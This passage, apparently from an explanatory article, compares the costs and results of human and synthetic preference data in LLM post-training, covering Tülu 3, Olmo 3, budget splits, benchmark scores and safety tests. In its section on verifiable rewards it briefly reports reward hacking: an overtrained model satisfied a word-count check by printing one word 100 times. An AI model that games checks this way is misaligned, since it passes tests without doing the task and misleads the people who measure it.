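For $400, a team can buy 307 human helpfulness pairs at $1.30 each or about 39,200 synthetic ones at $0.0102. For $13,000, it can buy 10,000 human pairs or 1.27 million synthetic ones. The researchers made only about 105,000 synthetic helpfulness pairs in total and stopped at $1,000, so the top of the range compares $13,000 of human data with at most $1,000 of synthetic data.

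### What the money bought

Synthetic data produced most of its improvement within the first few hundred dollars, after which win rates levelled off or fell. Olmo's win rate on helpfulness dropped from 87.6 to 79.4 per cent at the $1,000 level, while the share of its answers that broke off mid-sentence rose from 5.5 to 17.5 per cent. Banerjee and colleagues think the quality of the data limits the improvement, because one small model wrote every conversation and one judge labelled them all. On this view, more of the same data adds little, and training on it for longer can do harm.

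At every budget up to $1,000, synthetic data did at least as well as any human source. Models trained on HelpSteer3 stayed close to their untrained starting point until the $13,000 level, where Llama and Qwen passed their best synthetic results but Olmo did not. The experiment did not test helpfulness between $1,000 and $13,000, so human data could catch up anywhere in that range.

On summarization, human data didn't catch up for any of the three models. Llama won 59 per cent of its comparisons with $13,000 of human data, against 72 per cent at its synthetic best. Qwen, which could already summarise fairly well before training, first got worse:

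| Human pairs | Cost | Qwen's win rate on summaries |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | $0 | 41% |
| 307 | $400 | 21% |
| 769 | $1,000 | 28% |
| 3,000 | $3,900 | 31% |
| 6,000 | $7,800 | 42% |
| 10,000 | $13,000 | 52% |
| 12,000 | $15,600 | 53% |

A small project that spent $1,000 on 769 human pairs for this model would have made the model worse. It would have needed about $7,800 to return the model to its starting level.

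Mixing human and synthetic data did not help. Synthetic pairs are so much cheaper that a team spending 95 per cent of $13,000 on human data gets 9,500 human pairs and, with the remaining $650, about 64,000 synthetic ones. The numbers become roughly equal only when 99 per cent goes to human data. Across splits from 95 to 99 per cent, the average result was almost always worse than with the better source alone. Llama's summaries won 52 to 56 per cent of the time, less than with either source alone.

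But that experiment simply mixed both kinds of data in one training set. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a more successful way to combine them for training reward models. People verified fewer than 500,000 pairs, and an automatic process used those pairs to select tens of millions more. Adding 12 million unselected pairs had brought almost no gain. Human judgement may therefore be more useful for deciding which machine-made data to keep than as a small part of the final mixture.

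The human datasets also differed greatly in quality. Results with HelpSteer3 improved steadily with budget, while SHP left all three models worse than before training. SHP's makers did not pay people to compare answers but inferred preferences from Reddit scores, counting a comment as better if it outscored an earlier one. Reddit users reward jokes as well as useful advice, and limiting the data to four serious forums and to pairs with a clear difference in score did not fix the problem. Anthropic's data ranked between the two, but its place is less certain because the paper's appendix lists it as test material only.

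### How far to trust the result

The experiment compares whole datasets, which differ in more than who labelled them. SFT teaches a model to imitate the preferred answers, so who wrote those answers matters a great deal. The TL;DR pairs date from 2020, while a 2024 model wrote the synthetic summaries. The test's reference summaries come from the same 2020 collection, so a model that imitated the human data perfectly would win only about half its comparisons. Qwen won 52 per cent and Llama 59 per cent. DPO can take a model beyond its examples, but the main obstacle may still have been the old summaries rather than the human judgements about them. This explanation fits the result for HelpSteer3, the newest of the human datasets and the only one that caught up.

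A cleaner test would have people and a model label the same newly written pairs. At $1.30 each, 10,000 human labels would again cost $13,000. Until someone runs that test, the result is good evidence about which kind of existing dataset to use, but weaker evidence about whether people or models label better.

The training settings also favoured large datasets. Every model made two passes over its data in batches of 16, which gives about 38 SFT updates with 307 pairs and about 4,900 with 39,200. A team with only 307 pairs would probably train on them for more than two passes. LIMA used five to ten passes over 1,000 examples and produced a capable assistant, though with a much larger model and more carefully chosen data. Banerjee and colleagues say the smaller human datasets are too small to train on meaningfully, which is why they added the $13,000 level. The poor results at $400 and below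 therefore don't show that a few hundred human examples are worthless.

Then there is the AI judge that scored the results. Two of the researchers checked it by labelling 50 comparisons for each task. Because two people who guess will often agree by luck, the paper also reports Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p - c}{1 - c}$$

where *p* is the observed agreement and *c* the agreement expected by chance. On helpfulness, the two people agreed 80 per cent of the time and chance would give about 52, so κ = 0.28/0.48 = 0.58. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance.

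| Who is compared | Helpfulness | Summarization |
|---|---:|---:|
| The two people | 80% (κ 0.58) | 60% (κ 0.21) |
| Judge and first person | 72% (κ 0.43) | 78% (κ 0.56) |
| Judge and second person | 76% (κ 0.50) | 66% (κ 0.30) |

The judge agrees moderately well with each person, and on summaries it agrees with them better than they agree with each other. But with 50 comparisons, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points either way, and both people knew the study. Random errors by the judge would only pull the win rates towards 50 per cent, making the differences look smaller than they are. It would be more serious if the judge shared preferences with the model that labelled the synthetic data, because that would raise the synthetic scores in particular.

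One possible shared taste is for brevity. The judge's instructions for summaries put conciseness ahead of coverage, and models trained on synthetic data averaged 92 tokens, compared with 213 for models trained on human data. Brevity can't be the whole explanation, though, because models trained on the mixture averaged only 37 tokens and still lost more often than those trained on synthetic data.

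The conclusion is also more sensitive to the price of human labels than the paper suggests. Banerjee and colleagues tried prices from $1.00 to $1.60 and found little change. At Lambert's $5–20 per label, 10,000 pairs would cost $50,000–200,000, which would favor synthetic data even more. But *Skywork-Reward-V2* gives a much lower cost of $0.10–0.70 per pair, with each taking an annotator between ten seconds and five minutes. At ten cents, 10,000 pairs would cost $1,000. If such quick labels were as good as HelpSteer3's, human data would then beat synthetic data at equal cost on helpfulness for two of the three models.

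AI labels are cheaper still for simple tasks. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), people labeled TikTok comments for hate speech at 8.3 cents each, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 labeled nearly 26,000 comments for $28, or about a tenth of a cent each. Comparing two long answers is much harder, so the human price here is only a lower limit for preference data.

Like Alpaca's $600, the price of a synthetic pair leaves out what others paid to make the models it relies on, here Tülu 3 and Qwen3, which are free to download. The budgets also cover only data, not computing. All the experiments together took about 9,650 GPU-hours on A40s, an older NVIDIA chip, or roughly $10,000 at an assumed $1 an hour.

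The researchers trained no model above 8 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether the results apply to larger ones. They also used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters. The Georgia Tech pipeline simply sampled two answers from the same small model, and a stronger generator or a better choice of answers to compare could raise the synthetic ceiling. In *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), the average gain over four tests ranged from about 2 to 14 percentage points depending on the method for selecting the two answers to each prompt. The method with the largest gain was much less useful for training a reward model, so there may be no single best method.

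It also did not test safety. The helpfulness prompts came from the helpful part of Anthropic's data, so a model could score well without being given a dangerous request. None of the four projects has shown that cheap labels can replace the safety work that Meta paid for. The Zephyr paper predicted that synthetic safety data would be harder to produce. A generator trained to refuse dangerous requests won't readily write the bad answers that a safety pair needs, and a judge that consistently misses some kind of harm will repeat that error throughout the labels.

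### Dividing the budget between answers and comparisons

A team that has chosen a source of data still has to decide how to split its budget between example answers for SFT and preference pairs. Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) studied this split in *Balancing the Budget*, using over 1,000 training runs with budgets of 100 to 20,000 examples and models below 10 billion parameters. The tasks covered were summarization, helpfulness, following precise instructions and school mathematics.

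With fewer than 1,000 examples, using all of them for SFT worked best. As the number of examples grew beyond that, the best mix usually included a growing share of preference pairs, often three for each SFT example. On three of the four tasks, 5,000 examples with a quarter used for SFT did as well as 20,000 with three quarters used for SFT.

The savings depend on who does the work. Raghavendra and colleagues cite human prices of $0.50–1.00 for an example answer and $0.67 for a preference label, and paid GPT-4o $0.0023 and $0.0011. Using $1.00 for a human answer, the two datasets would cost:

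| Dataset | Human prices | GPT-4o prices |
|---|---:|---:|
| 5,000 examples, a quarter for SFT | $3,763 | $7 |
| 20,000 examples, three quarters for SFT | $18,350 | $40 |

A poor split wastes over $14,000 on human data but only $33 on AI data, so a small project that uses AI feedback can get the proportions wrong without losing much money on labelling.

Skipping SFT is a mistake, whatever the budget. When the researchers ran DPO directly on a base model, its mathematics hardly improved even with 10,000 examples. The base model often answered a problem with a single word or phrase, and DPO penalises moving far from the frozen copy, so the model had difficulty learning to work step by step. Spending less than 10 per cent of the budget on SFT before DPO improved results on mathematics tests by 15–20 per cent. Zephyr had earlier shown the same problem in chat, scoring only 4.76 on MT-Bench when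 trained with DPO but no SFT.

A follow-up, *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (2026), supports using small models to choose the split for larger ones. Its simulations with Llama models gave similar patterns when example answers cost more than preference labels, and the exact split mattered less as the answers became more expensive. A team could then do most of its trial runs on a small model, which would reduce computing costs as well as labeling costs.

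## Tülu 3: a nonprofit's post-training of Meta's own base model

The experiments with cheap labels used small models and mostly left out safety. In November 2024, Ai2 and the University of Washington tried to replace human labels in the post-training of a complete assistant, including its safety training. They started from the base weights of Llama 3.1, which Meta had already used to build its own assistant, Llama 3.1 Instruct.

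Tülu 3 and Meta's Llama Instruct share Meta's pretraining, so any difference between them comes from post-training. This makes the comparison close to a natural experiment. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM Post-Training*, an interview from the week of the release, Lambert said that closed laboratories can make the same kind of comparison by running their own methods on the Llama base models and measuring the result against Instruct.

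Lambert, who led the project, estimated in Interconnects that Tülu 3 cost more than $1 million, without any purchased human preference data, and guessed that Meta's post-training cost more than $50 million. Both figures are lower limits, so the exact ratio is unknown, but Meta probably spent tens of times as much.

### Prompts and example answers

Lambert and colleagues assembled 939,344 prompts for SFT. They took 57 per cent from public datasets and generated the rest, largely with personas. A language model that gets the same request for a coding problem thousands of times tends to repeat itself, so each request included a short description of a person, such as a machine-learning researcher who works on neural networks, and the model wrote a problem that suited that person.

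GPT-4o answered the new prompts, except for those requiring code, which Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered. Lambert acknowledged some legal uncertainty about training on such outputs. The team chose the mixture by finding the best data for each skill separately, combining these sets, and adjusting the result where a skill lagged. More than 30 per cent of the final prompts were mathematical. About 111,000, or 12 per cent, concerned safety, close to the share in Llama 2's training samples.

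The team also had to keep test questions out of the training data, since a model trained on a question can score well by reproducing a memorised answer. It rejected any dataset that overlapped with more than 2 per cent of a test. Several popular public datasets exceeded this limit, including one from NVIDIA and one built for a mathematics competition, both of which contained questions from the MATH test.

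Nobody outside Meta can run this check on Meta's data, but there is some indirect evidence. Researchers can make Llama Instruct produce prompts resembling those it was trained on, and Lambert said prompts obtained this way overlapped substantially with RewardBench, a test he had helped build from older tests. He did not consider this proof that Meta had trained on test questions.

### Preference pairs without people

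For DPO, the team built preference pairs using the same method as UltraFeedback and Zephyr, but with newer models. GPT-4o graded the answers for helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness. This produced about 270,000 pairs for the 8-billion-parameter model and about 330,000 for the 70-billion-parameter model.

Some of the answers came from Tülu 3 itself after SFT. Including them improved the results, for the same reason that Meta kept buying comparisons of its latest models' answers. New prompts also helped more than prompts the model had already seen in SFT.

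The team used a version of DPO that divides each answer's change in log-probability by its length in tokens, written |y|:

$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|} \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_w \mid x)} - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|} \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

In ordinary DPO, small changes in the log-probability of each token add up to a large total over a long answer, so length influences the loss. Length-normalized DPO divides each answer's total change by its number of tokens. Suppose the preferred answer has 100 tokens and has gained 5 in log-probability, while the other has 200 tokens and has lost 5. With β at 5, the value Lambert and colleagues used, the sigmoid's input is 0.25 + 0.125 = 0.375, and the loss is 0.52. The change in the longer answer counts half as much because that answer has twice as many tokens.

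PPO did no better than DPO in this project and cost more. Lambert suspected that the team could have improved it with enough work, but thought the time was better spent on data. The changes from Tülu 2 to Tülu 3, mostly better data, had raised scores by about 14 per cent, while an earlier switch from DPO to PPO had raised them by about 1 per cent.

### A verifiable reward, from prompt to update

The last stage, RLVR, used 29,946 prompts. About half came from the training sets of two mathematics tests, GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH (competition problems). The others gave instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words. What training maximises, on average, is the RLHF objective with the reward model's score replaced by the result of a check:

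$$v(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y \mid x)}, \qquad v(x,y) = \begin{cases} 10 & \text{if the answer passes} \\ 0 & \text{if it fails} \end{cases}$$

For example, a prompt might ask how many pencils a school has left after buying 15 boxes of 12 and handing out 130. The dataset contains the prompt and the correct answer, 50, but no worked solution. If the model writes that 15 × 12 = 180 and 180 − 130 = 50, a program extracts the final number, finds that it matches, and returns a reward of 10. If the model miscalculates 15 × 12 as 170 and answers 40, the reward is 0. The program checks only the final answer, so a lucky guess would also receive 10.

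If the first answer's log-probability is 2 higher than in the frozen copy and β is 0.05, the penalty is 0.1, which leaves a reward of 9.9. To update the assistant, PPO compares the reward with the one predicted by another model, the value model. If the assistant solves this sum 60 per cent of the time, the expected reward is 6. Ignoring the small penalty, the correct answer is 4 above expectation and becomes more probable, while the wrong one is 6 below and becomes less probable.

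Like a rubric, a check can score any number of new answers, and it costs almost nothing to run. But the model learns to pass the check, whether or not its answer is good. When Ai2 trained a model for too long on checkable instructions, then told it to include a certain word and write at least 100 words, it printed the word 100 times. A reward model trained on human choices might well have scored that answer low.

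In the 8-billion-parameter model, RLVR added 3.3 points on GSM8K, 1.7 on MATH and 1.3 on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions. Lambert attributed about 90 per cent of the performance to SFT and the rest to DPO and RLVR together. The idea for RLVR came partly from outside the team, a valuable contribution that would not appear in a budget. Lambert recalled that a person thanked in the paper's acknowledgements had told the team to try reinforcement learning on verifiable outputs.

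### The cost of the final runs and of finding the recipe

Multiplying the reported number of GPUs by the reported hours gives the computing for the final runs:

| Stage | 8B | 70B | 405B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SFT | 192 GPU-hours | 3,200 | not reported |
| DPO | 80 | 1,216 | not reported |
| RLVR | 520 | 2,880 | 11,776 |
| Total | 792 | 7,296 | – |

At $2 per GPU-hour, computing cost about $1,600 for the 8B model and $14,600 for the 70B model. The 405B model followed in January 2025, and its RLVR stage alone cost nearly $24,000. Ai2's *Scaling the Tülu 3 post-training recipes* (2025) reports that this stage used 256 GPUs, 16 to generate answers and 240 for training. Each round took about 2,075 seconds and cost roughly $295. The team saved money by using a value model of only 8 billion parameters, and it tuned the training settings little at this size. It stopped when it reached its computing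 limit, although the MATH score had not levelled off.

Finding the recipe was the expensive part. Lambert said that Ai2's internal leaderboard held more than a thousand models, many of them 8B versions trained for this project. If a thousand of them had each taken as much computing as the final 8B SFT run, the total would be 192,000 GPU-hours, or $384,000. He also recalled that an SFT run took 32 GPUs about a day, four times the published figure, which would raise the total to about $1.5 million. Manning's *Practical Issues*, an appendix to Lambert's textbook, mentions thousands of experiments and evaluations on models of about this size.

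Grading by language models cost an estimated $50,000 or more. Lambert thought human grading would have cost millions. Between 10 and 15 people worked on the project for most of its length, which was about four months by the time of the interview. At the $200,000 a year assumed for the invented project above, twelve people would cost $800,000 over four months. Grading and development runs bring the total to between $1.2 million and $2.4 million. Many contributors were students on lower pay, but the estimate of "more than $1 million" still looks right and possibly a little low.

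Ai2 could afford this because, unlike a typical academic group, it had a few thousand GPUs. Lambert said the grading bill hardly mattered next to their cost. A group that reuses the published recipe avoids most of the expense. Lambert estimated that the datasets, unchanged, would give 80 to 95 per cent of the achievable performance on another base model, and that a few rounds of adjustment would get the best results.

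### Scores against Meta and the closed models

Lambert and colleagues compared the 8B and 70B assistants on twelve scores, one of which combined six safety tests, and the 405B model on ten. The first column below averages all the scores. The second leaves out safety, and the third leaves out both safety and AlpacaEval 2, in which a GPT-4 model judges chat answers.

| Model | All scores | Without safety | Without safety and AlpacaEval 2 |
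|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tülu 3 8B | 64.8 | 62.9 | 65.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 62.2 | 61.0 | 64.7 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 76.0 | 74.9 | 77.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 73.4 | 73.1 | 77.1 |
| Tülu 3 405B | 80.7 | 80.0 | 83.6 |
| Llama 3.1 405B Instruct | 79.0 | 78.1 | 83.1 |

Tülu 3 had a higher average than Meta's models at every size, but much of its lead came from two scores, safety and AlpacaEval 2. Without them, its lead at 70B fell from 2.6 points to 0.3. On AlpacaEval 2, Tülu 3 70B scored 49.8 and Meta's model 33.4. GPT-4o had graded Tülu 3's preference data, so part of that gap may arise because GPT-4o and the AlpacaEval 2 judge favor similar answers, as with Zephyr. On the remaining tests, Ai2 roughly matched Meta, doing better on mathematics at 70B, for example, and worse on following precise instructions.

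Among the closed models, GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 64.7, GPT-4o mini 69.6 and Claude 3.5 Haiku 75.3, all below Tülu 3 70B. The 405B model came close to GPT-4o, which averaged 81.6, and scored one point more than DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, when safety tests were excluded. Such small gaps depend on how answers are scored. Lambert gave the example of a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model that scored about 6 on MATH when only Meta's answer format was accepted, and 74 when several formats were. All these scores date from late 2024 and January 2025, and newer models have since overtaken every model in the comparison.

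### Safety

Some of the six safety tests ask for harmful help directly and others disguise the request with tricks known as jailbreaks. XSTest also includes harmless questions that sound dangerous, so a model can't get a good score there by refusing everything. The average scores were:

| Model | 8B | 70B | 405B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tülu 3 after SFT | 93.1 | 94.4 | 87.7 |
| Tülu 3 after DPO | 87.2 | 89.0 | 85.5 |
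| Tülu 3, final | 85.5 | 88.3 | 86.7 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 75.2 | 76.5 | 86.8 |

The two smaller Tülu 3 models were well ahead of Meta's, while the largest was level with it. GPT-4o mini scored 84.9, GPT-4o 90.9 and Claude 3.5 Haiku 91.8. Excessive refusal doesn't explain the lead at 8B, since both models scored about 93 on XSTest. These results are much better evidence than those from Zephyr or LIMA that a project can teach a model to refuse harmful requests without buying new human labels. Removing the safety examples from SFT hardly changed the other scores, so safety training also did little harm to other skills.

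The two smaller models became less safe with each later stage. The 8B model's safety score fell 7.6 points between SFT and the final version, mostly on jailbreaks. In the preference-tuning stage, GPT-4o graded answers on four qualities that did not include harmlessness, and RLVR rewarded only correct maths answers and following instructions. Both stages may have weakened refusals for this reason. Adding safety to them might be a cheap fix, but someone would have to test it.

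Meta's lower scores also don't measure the safety of its whole product, which includes the Llama Guard 3 filter. A company with a separate filter can let the model itself refuse less. The six tests did not cover help with biological weapons or cyberattacks nearly as deeply as Meta's own assessments did.

### The tests that Ai2 held back

During development, the team repeatedly used its scores to decide what to do next. When the models were weak at one part of the MATH benchmark, such as intermediate algebra, the team made more training data for that part. This was legitimate because the new problems were not the test problems, but it made the final scores a poor guide to performance on other tasks. The team therefore kept a second set of tests for the same general skills and didn't use it until the recipe was finished.

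Tülu 3 had led by 2.6 points on the tests Ai2 targeted, but Llama 3.1 Instruct had the higher average on the others, by 2.2 points at 8B (36.4 to 34.2) and 4.1 points at 70B (51.3 to 47.2).

The comparison may be somewhat unfair to Ai2, because only its own team is known not to have seen the held-back tests. Meta had reported scores on two of them, the knowledge tests MMLU-Pro and GPQA, when it released Llama 3.1, so it may have aimed at those as Ai2 aimed at MATH. The held-back tests also included new kinds of checkable instructions, on which all the models did far worse than on IFEval. This suggests that Meta and other developers had fitted their models to IFEval as well. There was no held-back safety test, so nobody knows whether Tülu 3 would also have led on safety tests its team hadn't seen.

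### Did Meta waste its money?

Meta's models did better on the held-back tests, and the two teams were doing different jobs. The apparent match between the results of spending about $1 million and $50 million is therefore weak evidence that Meta wasted most of its budget.

Meta needed a product for many languages, long documents and long conversations. Ai2 included 100,000 multilingual examples but had no multilingual tests, and it abandoned its work on long contexts and multi-turn conversations because it had no tests it liked. Most of its prompts involved a single exchange, and Lambert expected the model to be worse than Llama at longer conversations. He also said that it would have a less consistent character than Anthropic's Claude, which matters to a company with many users. Benchmarks don't capture character, and none of these weaknesses lowered Tülu 3's average.

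Ai2 also benefited from doing its work after Meta. Lambert and colleagues wrote that they had used Meta's post-trained models as a target as soon as Meta published its report. They learned from the report which broad steps had worked, had the models' scores to beat, and could drop anything that did not help. For example, they dropped rejection sampling, which Meta had used in both Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, because the new answers the 8B model wrote for its own training were worse than those Ai2 already had from stronger models.

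Those stronger models were probably the most valuable outside resource Ai2 used. Lambert pointed out that Meta had to build and tune its 405-billion-parameter model to get a GPT-4-class teacher for its smaller models, whereas an open project could use the best model already available. Like Alpaca, Tülu 3 therefore relied on human judgement that another company had already paid for.

The labels that Ai2 replaced took up at most about half of a $50 million budget at Meta, based on the earlier estimate of $7–28 million for labels. Most of the rest went to staff, who also worked on the languages, tools and safety assessments that Ai2 left out.

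Still, the result seriously challenges the idea that every good assistant needs its own million human labels. Ai2 came close to Meta's quality in short English exchanges on well-known kinds of tasks, without buying any human labels. To find out whether Meta needed its labels, someone would have to repeat Meta's whole recipe with AI grades instead and test the result on everything the product does. Lambert had seen research in which AI preferences gave better benchmark scores than human ones. He distrusted the conclusion but could not say which experiment would expose the flaw.

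### What later recipes kept

RLVR has stayed relevant longer than Tülu 3's scores. Ai2 found that the method improved MATH scores more in the 405B model than in the smaller ones, and noted that DeepSeek had reported a similar result for R1 the same month. Lambert (2026), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, treats both RLVR and RLHF as basic parts of the subject.

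Developers have since given reinforcement learning a much larger role. Lambert outlines the recipe for GLM-5, a Chinese model from February 2026, as SFT followed by separate reinforcement learning stages for reasoning, agent work and general behaviour. Kimi K2.5, released a month earlier, went through SFT on text and then reinforcement learning on text and images, with tasks in coding, vision, reasoning and agent work. Neither outline includes a DPO stage. Ai2 kept all three of Tülu 3's stages for Olmo 3 but applied them to a base model it had pretrained itself.

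## Olmo 3: the full bill of a fully open model, failed runs included

Ai2 released Olmo 3 in November 2025. Because it had pretrained the base model itself, it could publish the data, code, training logs and intermediate versions for every stage. The models have 7 or 32 billion parameters. The Instruct models answer directly, while the Think models first write out their reasoning. Ai2 researchers also reported how much computing the whole family took, including failed runs, which almost no other developer does.

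### The price of the final model

Developers usually convert the GPU-hours of a training run into a single dollar figure. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, preferred to report how long the work took. From the start of training to the evaluation of Olmo 3 Think 32B, about 56 days passed on a cluster of 1,024 H100 GPUs. At $2 per GPU-hour, that comes to

$$56 \text{ days} \times 24 \text{ hours} \times 1{,}024 \text{ GPUs} \times \$2 \approx \$2.75 \text{ million}$$

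About 47 of those days went to pretraining, including a late phase on selected high-quality data (midtraining) and another on long documents. Post-training took the other nine days, which cost $442,000 at the same rate.

The nine days already include some discarded work. For SFT, Ai2 trained four copies of the model at once, each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours with a different learning rate (the size of each update). It merged two of them and dropped the others. Trying several learning rates for DPO took only about 18 hours of computing, but the stage lasted days because the cluster was unstable. Reinforcement learning took about five days, including at least one lost to similar trouble. The $442,000 is the price of reserving the cluster for all nine days. The runs themselves used less than the reserved capacity, since a single reinforcement learning run on the 32B model needed only 224 GPUs.

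After the release, Ai2 continued its best reinforcement learning run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs and published the result as Olmo 3.1 Think 32B. The extension took 21 × 24 × 224 = 112,896 GPU-hours, or about $226,000, which adds 8 per cent to the bill. The score on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, rose from 72.5 to 78.1, and the score on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, rose from 47.6 to 68.1. The scores had not levelled off when Ai2 stopped the run because it had reached its compute limit.

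The team had already developed its recipe on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer. None of these sums, including the $2.75 million, covers that work.

### Counting the development runs

In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) added up the computing used for both sizes of Olmo 3 and all the Think and Instruct models. Morrison and Smith had worked on Olmo 3. Final runs took 1.49 million of the 8.34 million GPU-hours, and development took the other 82.2 per cent.

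| Stage | All GPU-hours | Final runs | Development | Total at $2 per hour |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Pretraining | 4,074,452 | 1,284,762 | 68.5% | $8.1 million |
| Midtraining and data mixing | 2,481,054 | 62,183 | 97.5% | $5.0 million |
| SFT | 299,635 | 21,293 | 92.9% | $0.6 million |
| DPO | 67,269 | 1,947 | 97.1% | $0.1 million |
| Reinforcement learning: training | 503,049 | 35,605 | 92.9% | $1.0 million |
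| Reinforcement learning: generating answers | 909,581 | 79,537 | 91.3% | $1.8 million |
| Total | 8,335,040 | 1,485,329 | 82.2% | $16.7 million |

The family therefore cost about six times the $2.75 million reported for its largest Think model. Much of the development served both sizes, so the 32B model's share can't be cleanly separated. Morrison and colleagues count 95,900 GPU-hours for all the reinforcement learning of the 32B Think model, but by the other paper's account, the 21-day extension alone should have used more. Interruptions during those 21 days may account for the difference.

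DPO shows how misleading a final run can be. Ai2 released four models trained this way, a Think and an Instruct model at each size, and their final runs took 286, 661, 225 and 775 GPU-hours, or 1,947 in all. The whole stage took 67,269, so the development share is

$$\frac{67{,}269 - 1{,}947}{67{,}269} = \frac{65{,}322}{67{,}269} = 97.1\%$$

The final runs cost about $3,900, and the whole stage cost $134,500. Ai2 spent more than 33 hours on alternatives for every hour that went into a released model.

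Post-training took 1.78 million GPU-hours in total, or $3.6 million, of which the final runs account for $277,000. The total is about 13 times the cost of the final runs, near the bottom of Lambert's range of 10 to 100.

The development share is higher in post-training because the final runs are short, while each stage requires its own choices of data, rewards and settings. An earlier study of Ai2 models, which mostly covered pretraining, put development at about half of all computing. Morrison and colleagues attribute the increase to the number of stages, since a project that only pretrains a model goes through one main cycle of experiments, while Olmo 3 went through at least six. Ai2 does not seem to have been unusually wasteful. Epoch AI estimated from financial disclosures that final runs account for only 10–23 per cent of research and development computing at three major AI companies.

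Even the $16.7 million figure is incomplete. Ai2 also used 4.9 million GPU-hours on Frontier, a US government supercomputer, to generate synthetic training data and filter out prompts that were too easy. The table excludes these hours because Frontier's chips are slower than H100s. At an assumed 50 cents each, they would add $2.4 million. The Olmo 3 paper lists 30 core contributors. If each worked on the project for a year at the $200,000 assumed in the invented project above, staff cost another $6 million. On these assumptions, the whole project cost about $25 million, nine times the published figure.

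For a group that uses the published recipe, repeating only the last part of the post-training would cost:

| Model | GPU-hours | At $2 per hour |
|---|---:|---:|
| 7B Instruct | 4,169 | $8,300 |
| 7B Think | 10,046 | $20,100 |
| 32B Instruct | 7,128 | $14,300 |
| 32B Think | 96,561 | $193,100 |

All four begin after the Think and Instruct models' shared SFT stage, which trains on written-out reasoning. With that stage included, a university could repeat the post-training of the 7B Instruct model for about $13,000, not counting staff. A group that wants a different result, such as a model for another language, will also need its own development runs.

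### Why reinforcement learning spends so much on generating answers

Reinforcement learning took up 79 per cent of the computing for Olmo 3's post-training, and almost two thirds of that went on generating answers. A language model has to generate tokens one at a time, because each depends on those before it, but training can process all the tokens of a finished answer together.

The Think models' long reasoning made this much worse. Their attempts averaged more than 10,000 tokens and could run to about 32,000. For the 32B model, Ai2 used 160 GPUs to generate answers and 64 to train on them, and the training GPUs still spent most of their time waiting for answers. In one typical run, each step took about 1,000 seconds, of which training needed only 125. Counting DPO and reinforcement learning, post-training the 32B Think model used 17 times as much energy as post-training the 32B Instruct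 model.

The model learns nothing from a prompt when all its answers earn the same reward, as in the example of the lease memos. If it makes eight attempts at a problem it solves half the time, the chance that all eight have the same result is 2 × 0.5⁸, or less than 1 per cent. If it solves the problem 90 per cent of the time, the chance that all eight are correct is 0.9⁸, or 43 per cent. As the model improves, it therefore learns nothing from a growing share of its attempts unless someone gives it harder problems.

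Ai2 dealt with this in two ways. Before training the 7B model, Ai2 had it try each problem eight times and removed the problems it solved more than five times. During training, the software kept drawing new prompts until it had enough groups with mixed results.

Uneven length causes another kind of waste. If a set of answers starts together and the next set has to wait for the longest to finish, the capacity used for shorter answers stands idle. With an average of 14,628 tokens and a maximum of 32,000, the idle share could reach

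$$\frac{32{,}000 - 14{,}628}{32{,}000} = 54\%$$

Ai2's software instead started a new answer as soon as an old one ended, and updated the model while answers were still in progress. In a two-hour benchmark, these and other changes raised generation speed from 881 to 2,949 tokens per second. Reinforcement learning for the 7B Think model took about 15 days the first time and six days when Ai2 repeated it with the new software.

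Work with tools will push the cost up again, because an agent has to act and wait for results as well as reason. In *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, a talk at Cornell University, Lambert (2026) cites figures from one day of a production run at Microsoft AI. The median attempt took two minutes for following instructions and 93 minutes for software engineering, where the model had 249 exchanges with its environment. Lambert also cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training's share of computing at Anthropic and OpenAI rose from 5 per cent in early 2024 to 55 per cent in late 2026. The share for Olmo 3 was 21 per cent, so a nonprofit that wants to follow the current recipes faces a larger bill than Ai2 paid.

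### Delta learning: when a comparison helps and an example harms

Tülu 3's method of grading answers from several models suited the Think models less well, because few open models show their full reasoning, so there were few useful answers to grade. Ai2 turned to delta learning, an idea from a 2025 study led by Scott Geng, who became one of Olmo 3's core contributors. The idea is that the value of a preference pair depends mainly on how much better one answer is than the other. A model can therefore improve by learning to prefer one answer to a worse one, even when training on the better answer alone would not help or would make the model worse.

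For each of 200,000 prompts, Qwen3 32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, wrote the preferred answer and the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B wrote the rejected one. Ai2 assumed the larger model's answer was better instead of having the pairs judged, so the labels cost nothing beyond the computing to write the answers.

Ai2 tested the idea on a development version of the 7B Think model. The scores are averages over ten tests.

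| Model | Average score |
|---|---:|
| Qwen3 32B, which wrote the preferred answers | 83.2 |
| Qwen3 0.6B, which wrote the rejected answers | 35.1 |
| Olmo 3 7B after SFT | 70.3 |
| The same model after more SFT on the preferred answers | 64.5 |
| The same model after DPO on the pairs | 72.9 |

The same preferred answers lowered the score by almost six points when Olmo imitated them and raised it by 2.6 when Olmo learned to prefer them to worse ones. The formulas for the two methods suggest why. Write ∇ log π(y) for the change to the model's parameters that raises the log-probability of answer *y* fastest. The two kinds of training then move the model in these directions:

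$$\text{SFT:}\quad \nabla \log \pi(y_w \mid x) \qquad\qquad \text{DPO:}\quad \nabla \log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi(y_l \mid x)$$

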